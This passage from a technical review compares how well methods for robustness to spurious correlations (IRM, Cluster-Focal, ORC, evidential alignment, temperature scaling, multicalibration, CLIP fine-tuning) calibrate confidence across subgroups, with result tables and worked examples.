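On the coloured datasets, every version of IRM has a far lower ECE than ERM. But on Colored FashionMNIST, the more accurate a version is, the higher its ECE. Subtracting ECE from accuracy gives between 53% and 60% for every version on both datasets. This would happen if all these models gave nearly every image a confidence in the high fifties, whatever their accuracy. An ideal model that ignored colour on Colored MNIST would report 75% confidence. The IRM versions seem to rely less on colour, since their accuracy is more than twice that of ERM, but their confidence is probably much too low. The paper doesn't report NLL or average confidence, which could test this.

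On PACS and VLCS, the advantage over ERM disappears. Averaged over the two, ECE is 17.5% for ERM, 18.8% for IRMv1, 17.9% for BIRM and 18.1% for BLO. One reason may be that Yoshida and Slavakis set the penalty strength to 1,000,000 on the coloured datasets but to 1 on these two. Over all four datasets, the new penalties lower IRMv1's average ECE only slightly, from 16.4% to 15.2% and 16.1%.

The ranking of the versions also changes between the two papers. Both tested PACS models on paintings, and ERM's ECE was about 13% in each. BIRM had the highest ECE in the 2024 paper, at 18.6%, but in the 2025 paper its ECE was 12.9%, about the same as ERM's. BIRM's accuracy was also nine points higher in the 2025 paper, so the difference may come from the network or the training settings.

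### Other comparisons that report calibration

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) warn against treating a low ECE as evidence of sound decision rules. They compared five language models on eight text classification tasks, but did not compare methods for generalising to new environments. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if one of the three words that influenced it most was also among the words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data.

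They report that better-calibrated models tended to rely more on shortcuts, but their table does not show this consistently. Among the five models on each task, a lower ECE goes with more shortcuts on three tasks and with fewer on four, and on the eighth all the models have the same ECE. That eighth task, sorting news articles by topic, supports their more general warning, because shortcuts influenced at least 92% of each model's predictions, yet the ECE was only 0.01. Their definition of a shortcut also includes legitimate clues, such as "awesome" in a positive review. Because they did not compare calibration across environments, their results neither confirm nor contradict those on IRM.

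In a closer comparison, Liu and colleagues trained ERM, IRM, Group DRO and two other methods on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. Their main results use a squared version of ECE and average over the training methods. They report the usual ECE in a separate test of ERM and VREx, which penalises the variance of the loss between environments. Each cell shows accuracy and ECE in the unseen environment, in percent, for two ways of choosing when to stop training.

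| Method and dataset | Stop at best accuracy in training environments | Stop at best accuracy in left-out environments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, OfficeHome | 65.8 / 11.7 | 65.8 / 9.3 |
| VREx, OfficeHome | 57.6 / 13.7 | 57.2 / 12.4 |
| ERM, TerraIncognita | 46.2 / 32.3 | 46.2 / 28.6 |
| VREx, TerraIncognita | 40.5 / 26.2 | 39.9 / 22.4 |

The second column comes from extra training runs that each left out one more environment and used it for validation. VREx is worse calibrated than ERM on OfficeHome. On TerraIncognita, it is better calibrated but less accurate. The stopping rule changes ECE by 1.3 to 3.8 points with almost no effect on accuracy, so ECE differences of a few points between methods can depend on when training stops.

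Good calibration in the training environments did not reliably carry over to new ones. Liu and colleagues took the checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy and ranked them by a combination of NLL and per-label calibration error. The average correlation between the rankings in the training and unseen environments was 0.51 on OfficeHome, but only 0.09 on PACS and 0.11 on TerraIncognita. Temperature scaling fitted on the training environments lowered the squared ECE in the unseen environment for only five of ten combinations of dataset and training method.

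## Methods that aim at group robustness and calibration together

Most of the methods compared so far were designed to improve accuracy on rare groups or invariance, and researchers measured calibration only afterwards. A few methods are also designed to improve calibration in the worst group. The best documented, Cluster-Focal, roughly halves the worst subgroup's calibration error in most comparisons, with little loss of accuracy, but more than half of that gain seems to come from ordinary focal loss. Recalibrating a trained model takes less computation, and how well it works depends on the mix of images used.

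### Cluster-Focal

In *Mitigating Calibration Bias Without Fixed Attribute Grouping for Improved Fairness*, Shui, Szeto and colleagues (2023) propose a method that uses no subgroup information in training, because a medical model can be well calibrated over all patients but badly overconfident for older ones, and it may be unclear in advance which patients to check.

The first stage trains an ERM model and computes a gap for every training image, where $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence and $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted label:

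$$\text{gap}(x_i) = \bigl| \, \hat{p}_i - \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y_i\} \, \bigr|$$

A correct prediction at 95% confidence has a gap of 0.05, and a wrong one at the same confidence has a gap of 0.95. K-means, which groups nearby values, then divides the images into four clusters by their gaps. The second stage trains a new model with focal loss ($\gamma = 3$), averaged within each cluster and then across clusters, so that every cluster has the same total weight. The confidently misclassified images usually form a small cluster, so each of them counts for much more than it would under ERM.

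On Waterbirds, the ideal background-only model has four gap values, 0.02, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.98, one for each group. K-means would recover the four groups without background labels, and the second stage would balance them. A network that has memorised its training images has gaps near zero everywhere, so its clusters would mean little. Shui and colleagues trained the first model for fewer epochs than the second (10 against 60 on one dataset, 300 against 600 on the other), which may help avoid memorisation.

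However, the gap depends on the true label, so the clusters also split images that are merely ambiguous. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 100 skin photographs, 90 of them harmless, and correctly assigns each a 90% probability of being harmless. With two clusters, the 10 exceptions would have the same total weight as the other 90, so the new model would assign a probability of 50%. Cluster-Focal can therefore lower confidence even when no cue misleads the model. That may still be an improvement if the network is overconfident.

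Shui and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, and on brain scans of 602 patients with multiple sclerosis (MS), where the model predicts whether new or growing lesions will appear within two years. They compared it with ERM, JTT and two other methods that need no subgroup labels, ARL and EIIL. In ARL, a second network competes with the classifier by raising the weights of examples on which the classifier does badly. EIIL infers environments from the data and trains for invariance across them. Each cell below gives the worst-subgroup ECE, computed with equal-mass bins, and then the worst-subgroup F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the categories for skin lesions.

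| Dataset and subgroups | ERM | JTT | ARL | EIIL | Cluster-Focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, age | 0.204 / 0.654 | 0.204 / 0.675 | 0.202 / 0.653 | 0.179 / 0.656 | 0.072 / 0.677 |
| Skin, sex | 0.130 / 0.629 | 0.108 / 0.651 | 0.142 / 0.620 | 0.143 / 0.621 | 0.056 / 0.630 |
| MS, age | 0.300 / 0.604 | 0.367 / 0.593 | 0.277 / 0.596 | 0.212 / 0.542 | 0.129 / 0.631 |
| MS, sex | 0.177 / 0.770 | 0.248 / 0.749 | 0.208 / 0.750 | 0.162 / 0.728 | 0.080 / 0.749 |
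| MS, lesion volume | 0.262 / 0.511 | 0.356 / 0.566 | 0.275 / 0.502 | 0.210 / 0.531 | 0.123 / 0.495 |
| MS, active lesions | 0.239 / 0.674 | 0.301 / 0.677 | 0.257 / 0.668 | 0.270 / 0.669 | 0.202 / 0.658 |

Cluster-Focal has the lowest calibration error in every row. Its F1 is higher than ERM's in three rows and lower in the other three, and the difference is never more than 0.03. JTT raises the worst subgroup's calibration error in all four MS comparisons, including the one for lesion volume, where it improves F1.

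These subgroups can be based on real predictors of the outcome rather than spurious cues. For example, active lesions, which take up a contrast agent in the scan, are a sign that new lesions will follow. ECE is a fair measure within these subgroups because a doctor can tell which one a patient belongs to without knowing the outcome, whereas it isn't fair within Waterbirds groups, which are defined partly by the label.

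In the last row, Cluster-Focal cuts the error from 0.239 to 0.076 for patients without active lesions but raises it from 0.124 to 0.202 for patients with them. This is probably because ERM was already right about most patients with active lesions (its F1 there is 0.912) and focal loss lowered the confidence of good predictions. Shui and colleagues report an improvement of more than 20 points over JTT, but that figure fits only the patients without active lesions. The worst subgroups of Cluster-Focal and JTT differ by 10 points.

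The MS test set also has only about 180 patients. With ten bins and an accuracy near 80%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.08 on the whole set from noise alone, and more within each subgroup. Differences of a few hundredths between methods are uninformative. Noise can hardly explain a fall from 0.300 to 0.129, however, because it inflates the error of both models.

To find out which part of the method does the work, Shui and colleagues swapped out its components on the MS data:

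| Variant | Age: worst ECE / worst F1 | Sex: worst ECE / worst F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.300 / 0.604 | 0.177 / 0.770 |
| Focal loss without clusters | 0.188 / 0.625 | 0.119 / 0.742 |
| Clusters with cross-entropy | 0.263 / 0.616 | 0.208 / 0.730 |
| Clusters with Group DRO | 0.301 / 0.535 | 0.220 / 0.729 |
| True subgroups with focal loss | 0.165 / 0.584 | 0.107 / 0.713 |
| True subgroups with Group DRO | 0.237 / 0.650 | 0.200 / 0.750 |
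| Cluster-Focal | 0.129 / 0.631 | 0.080 / 0.749 |

Focal loss without clusters achieves 60% to 65% of the reduction in worst-subgroup error. Adding clusters to focal loss reduces the error further, but adding them to cross-entropy helps only a little for age and hurts for sex. Group DRO with the true age groups has the highest F1 of any variant for older patients, yet its calibration error for them is nearly twice that of Cluster-Focal. A method can therefore fix most of a subgroup's accuracy problem while leaving most of its overconfidence.

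### Ordering risk and confidence by group

*Improving Group-Based Robustness and Calibration via Ordered Risk and Confidence Regularization* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2022) addresses spurious correlations directly. Its method, ORC, sorts the groups by how strongly each carries the correlation. One penalty pushes the groups' average training losses into that order, on the principle that images without the usual cue should take precedence over images with it. On Waterbirds, this presumably means a lower training loss for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water. To improve calibration, a second penalty orders the groups by the model's confidence.

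Shin and colleagues report that ORC improves both group robustness and calibration on synthetic and real data. They also report that other robust models still have large calibration errors. SubpopBench partly supports this second finding, because the methods with the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA had more than twice the ECE of ERM.

Ordering groups by confidence does not determine how confident the model should be in each group. A model with 99% confidence in one group and 97% in another satisfies the same order as one with 80% and 70%, but if both have the same accuracy in each group, at most one can be calibrated. The order that holds in training may also be wrong for new images. In the strongly regularised Group DRO model of Sagawa and colleagues, accuracy fell much more from training to test images in the smallest group than in the largest. If ORC gives the rare group the highest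 confidence because its training loss is lowest, it could increase overconfidence in the group where the model generalises worst. Measuring ECE for each background would show whether this happens.

### Evidential Alignment

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses the word "calibration" in a different sense. Its "evidential calibration" retrains a network's last layer so that the network relies less on spurious cues. The method does use the model's uncertainty, though, and its loss affects confidence.

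In the first stage, the last layer outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of the $K$ labels. The numbers $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of label probabilities. With $S$ as the sum of the $\alpha_k$, the expected probability of label $k$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[p_k] = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

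Evidence of 8 and 0 for two labels gives the first label a probability of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.2, while evidence of 98 and 10 gives the same probability with an uncertainty of 0.02. The model can therefore distinguish predictions based on little evidence from those based on a lot, which an ordinary softmax output cannot do. The training loss is the cross-entropy of the expected probabilities plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty for moving away from the distribution with no evidence.

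The second stage retrains the last layer on half of the validation set. It samples the classes equally often and weights each image by 1 if the first model classified it correctly and by $u$ if not. By Ye and colleagues' formulas, $S$ is never below $K$, so $u$ is never above 1 and a misclassified image can't count for more than a correctly classified one. This contradicts their description of the weighting as giving misclassified images extra weight.

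The first-stage penalty is also strong enough to keep confidence very low. Take two labels and images that always show the first one. The best model has no evidence for the second label, and its loss as a function of $\alpha_1 = a$, at the full penalty strength of 1, is

$$\log(a + 1) - 1 + \frac{1}{a}$$

The minimum is at $a \approx 1.62$, where $a^2 = a + 1$. An ideal model that could be certain of the label would assign it a probability of only 0.62, with an uncertainty of 0.76. The weights of misclassified images would then all lie between 0.76 and 1, which makes the second stage almost the same as class-balanced retraining. Such retraining alone works well on Waterbirds, as the results of DFR without group labels show. Trained networks will deviate from this ideal, and on CelebA Ye and colleagues got their best results by combining class balancing with their penalties.

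The reported results are accuracies. Without group labels, worst-group accuracy rises from 72.6% with ERM to 92.2% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 84.4% on CelebA. The second stage trains with ordinary cross-entropy but penalises moving the weights away from their first-stage values, so some of the underconfidence could remain in the final model.

The accuracies on the CheXpert X-rays imply that the model is overconfident when it reports that an X-ray is normal. The method raises worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 73.6%, while average accuracy falls from 90.8% to 79.9%. The test set is described as having 614 X-rays with a finding and 54 without. An accuracy of 79.9% on those images means about 134 errors, so even if the model recognised all 54 normal X-rays, at most 29% of its "no finding" answers would be right. With two labels, its confidence in an answer is at least 50%, so it must be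 overconfident in its "no finding" answers by at least 21 points on average. The model leans towards the rare label, as on CelebA, but here a doctor might act on its answer.

### Temperature scaling after robust training

Post-hoc recalibration can follow any training method, and temperature scaling leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so it does not lower worst-group accuracy. Recalibration needs held-out images that resemble those the model will be used on. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that a significant shift in the test data may require further corrections, and *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) notes that temperature scaling has no mechanism to improve calibration on shifted data.

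Suppose a two-label model outputs 98% confidence for every image. It is right on 96% of images with common backgrounds and 70% of those with rare ones, and rare backgrounds make up 5% of the training data. The table shows the ECE after fitting the temperature on different images.

| Temperature fitted on | Temperature | ECE, training mix | ECE, equal mix | ECE, rare backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
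| Nothing (original model) | 1 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Training mix | 1.35 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Equal mix of backgrounds | 2.45 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Each background separately | 1.22 and 4.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A temperature fitted on data with the training set's mix of backgrounds hardly helps on images where the model is most overconfident. Fitting the temperature on a balanced set instead halves the calibration error on rare backgrounds but makes the model underconfident on common ones.

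Separate temperatures solve the problem in this example. Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues (2023) propose this for sensitive attributes such as sex in *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models*, choosing each new example's temperature by its attribute. They also prove that a model calibrated within each subgroup is calibrated overall. For images, the subgroups have to be defined by background alone, because choosing a temperature for "waterbirds on land" would require already knowing the type of bird.

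When the background of a new image is unknown, a model could infer which temperature to use. *MT-CC* (2026) learns to make this choice for networks that learn new classes in stages. On CIFAR-100, its learned groups gave an ECE of 4.5%, compared with 5.5% for groups based on confidence. That work concerns old and new classes, so it only hints at what might work for misleading backgrounds.

Even a separate temperature for each background protects only against a change in how common each background is, and fails if the link between background and label changes. The background-only Waterbirds model is perfectly calibrated on each background of the training set, so the best temperature for both is 1. Its ECE on the test set with equal groups is still 0.42. If the temperatures were fitted on equal groups instead, the best value for both backgrounds would be infinite, which would make every predicted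 probability 0.5.

Temperature scaling also can't correct the shift that reweighting causes, because label weights add a constant to the logit and temperature scaling only divides the logit. Platt scaling fits both a factor and a constant, so it can remove the shift. For the robust CelebA models that predict "blond" too often, Platt scaling on images with the normal mix should help more than temperature scaling. But the model would then correctly label fewer blond men, because changing the constant moves the cutoff between the labels.

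Recalibration can also matter before robust training. Methods such as JTT and Cluster-Focal use a first model's errors to decide which examples to emphasise. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) tests a method of this kind, MARLA, whose weights depend on the probability that an ERM model gives to the true label. Adjusting those probabilities with a temperature fitted on validation data raised worst-group accuracy from 94.2% to 97.6% on the GRACE dataset and left it practically unchanged on hospital data from MIMIC-IV (78.2% and 78.1%). The largest change across all the temperatures tried on the two datasets was 3.7 points.

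### Calibration on many overlapping groups

Fitting one temperature per background assumes that the backgrounds are the only subgroups that matter. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated on many possibly overlapping subgroups at once, such as women, older people and older women. The original algorithm searches for a subgroup in which the predictions within some range are too high or too low on average, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no such subgroup.

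Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether this separate step is worthwhile. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, text and image data, with 10 to 20 subgroups per dataset. On tabular data, the algorithms barely improved worst-subgroup calibration for simple neural networks trained with ERM. They helped more on images. Each table cell shows the overall ECE, followed by the ECE of the worst subgroup. ViT is a pretrained vision transformer, and the game-based algorithm is a later alternative to the original multicalibration algorithm.

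| Correction | Camelyon17, ViT | Camelyon17, DenseNet-121 | CelebA, ViT | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.021 / 0.076 | 0.006 / 0.047 | 0.016 / 0.069 | 0.008 / 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.025 / 0.046 | 0.015 / 0.052 | 0.028 / 0.072 | 0.017 / 0.046 |
| Platt scaling | 0.014 / 0.049 | 0.006 / 0.062 | 0.009 / 0.047 | 0.005 / 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.001 / 0.031 | 0.002 / 0.047 | 0.005 / 0.057 | 0.003 / 0.051 |
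| Multicalibration, original | 0.003 / 0.018 | 0.003 / 0.018 | 0.008 / 0.031 | 0.006 / 0.024 |
| Multicalibration, game-based | 0.006 / 0.047 | 0.005 / 0.056 | 0.006 / 0.038 | 0.006 / 0.032 |

The original algorithm has the lowest worst-subgroup calibration error in all four columns, although its lead over ERM for the CelebA ResNet is no larger than the variation between runs. Isotonic regression always has the lowest overall error, but for the CelebA ResNet it has the highest worst-subgroup error, so choosing a correction by overall ECE would have meant choosing the worst one for that subgroup. Temperature scaling always raised the overall ECE.

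Some of the harm may come from having less training data. The corrections need images that the network wasn't trained on, so Hansen and colleagues held out up to 40% of the training set. The accuracy of the CelebA ResNet was 94.5% with all the data and about 93.4% with every correction. Reusing the training images seldom helps, because a network that fits them well has no violations on them for the algorithm to find.

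Rare groups often have too few examples for these algorithms. Hansen and colleagues cite theory that the original algorithm needs on the order of $1/(\alpha^4 \lambda^{1.5})$ examples, where $\alpha$ is the error it tolerates and $\lambda$ is the width of its prediction ranges. If both are 0.1, that is about 300,000 examples before any constant factor, while the Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images. This is a worst-case bound, but Hansen and colleagues also found that the algorithms were prone to overfitting and very sensitive to their settings, and they only considered subgroups with more than 0.5% of the data. They advise trying isotonic regression or Platt scaling first and checking whether the worst subgroup's error is acceptable. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) still lists the repeated rounding of predictions to a few fixed values as one of the difficulties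 with such algorithms.

All of these corrections were applied to ERM models, so the results do not show how they would affect a Group DRO model. The test images also seem to come from sources the models were trained on. The Camelyon17 models were about 97% accurate, while the uncorrected models that Wald and colleagues tested on images from a new hospital were 67% to 72% accurate.

Hansen and colleagues also warn that any imperfect model is miscalibrated on some definable group, such as the images it gets wrong. Multicalibration on that group would require a perfect classifier. This warning applies to all work on hard examples.

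### Whether the two goals conflict

Cluster-Focal improved both calibration and accuracy in half of Shui and colleagues' comparisons. They still describe an inherent trade-off between the two, on the grounds that a model can be calibrated by guessing at random with low confidence. That example doesn't show that a useful model has to give up accuracy to become calibrated.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, which introduced multicalibration in 2017, argues that a model can be calibrated within every subgroup with little loss of usefulness. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that each correction to a subgroup's probabilities can only lower the squared error, or any other proper loss, provided the model is allowed to become more complex. With enough data, calibrating every subgroup therefore improves the probabilities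 on average.

High worst-group accuracy can conflict with low average loss. For example, the blurred bird on land discussed earlier has a 10% chance of being a waterbird in the training mix. A calibrated model gives "waterbird" a probability of 10% and predicts "landbird". A model trained with group weights gives it 87% and predicts "waterbird", which helps the rare group but is badly overconfident on images that follow the training mix. If a model must predict its most probable label, no single probability can be right for that mix and also lead it to predict "waterbird" for this image.

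Dropping that last condition removes the conflict. A system could keep the calibrated probability of 10% and still answer "waterbird" for any bird on land whose probability of being a waterbird is above 1.6%, the cutoff implied by the group weights. It would make the same decision as the reweighted model but report a calibrated confidence. However, the system would have to know the background of each new image, and users would have to accept answers that are probably wrong.

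Group robustness and calibration may also benefit from emphasising different examples during training. Robust methods emphasise hard examples. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) derives a calibration loss from selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer when it is unsure. The resulting weights resemble those of inverse focal loss, which emphasises easy examples. But ordinary focal loss, which emphasises hard examples, often improves calibration too, by offsetting overconfidence. Knowing whether a method emphasises easy or hard examples is therefore not enough to predict whether it will calibrate well.

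### Pretrained vision-language models

Many image classifiers now start from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP can classify images without further training ("zero-shot") by comparing each image with short texts such as "a photo of a waterbird". A softmax over the similarities gives the probabilities. These models can also rely on backgrounds, but research on this problem has concentrated on accuracy. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluates 194 vision-language models for robustness to spurious correlations and finds that the size and curation of the training data predict robustness more reliably than model scale. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses the vision-language model itself to infer the misleading attribute, then trains the text prompt with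 a reweighted loss. It evaluates the result by worst-group accuracy and its gap from overall accuracy, not by calibration.

The closest evidence on confidence under a spurious cue comes from *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025). It proposes a confidence score that also compares each image with a few training images of the predicted class. On Waterbirds, the score still separated right from wrong answers better than the model's highest softmax probability did, but by a smaller margin than on other datasets. The paper attributes the smaller margin to a shift caused by the spurious correlation. This makes sense, since most of the example images of waterbirds show water, and a landbird on water will resemble them. Like AUC, this test depends only on how the score ranks the answers, so it does not measure calibration.

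*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* finds that, under other kinds of shift, existing methods for robust fine-tuning improve accuracy on the shifted data but produce models with a higher ECE there than the zero-shot model they started from. A fine-tuned CLIP model with better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds could have the same problem. An easy way to check would be to compute its ECE separately for land and water backgrounds and compare the results with those of the zero-shot model.
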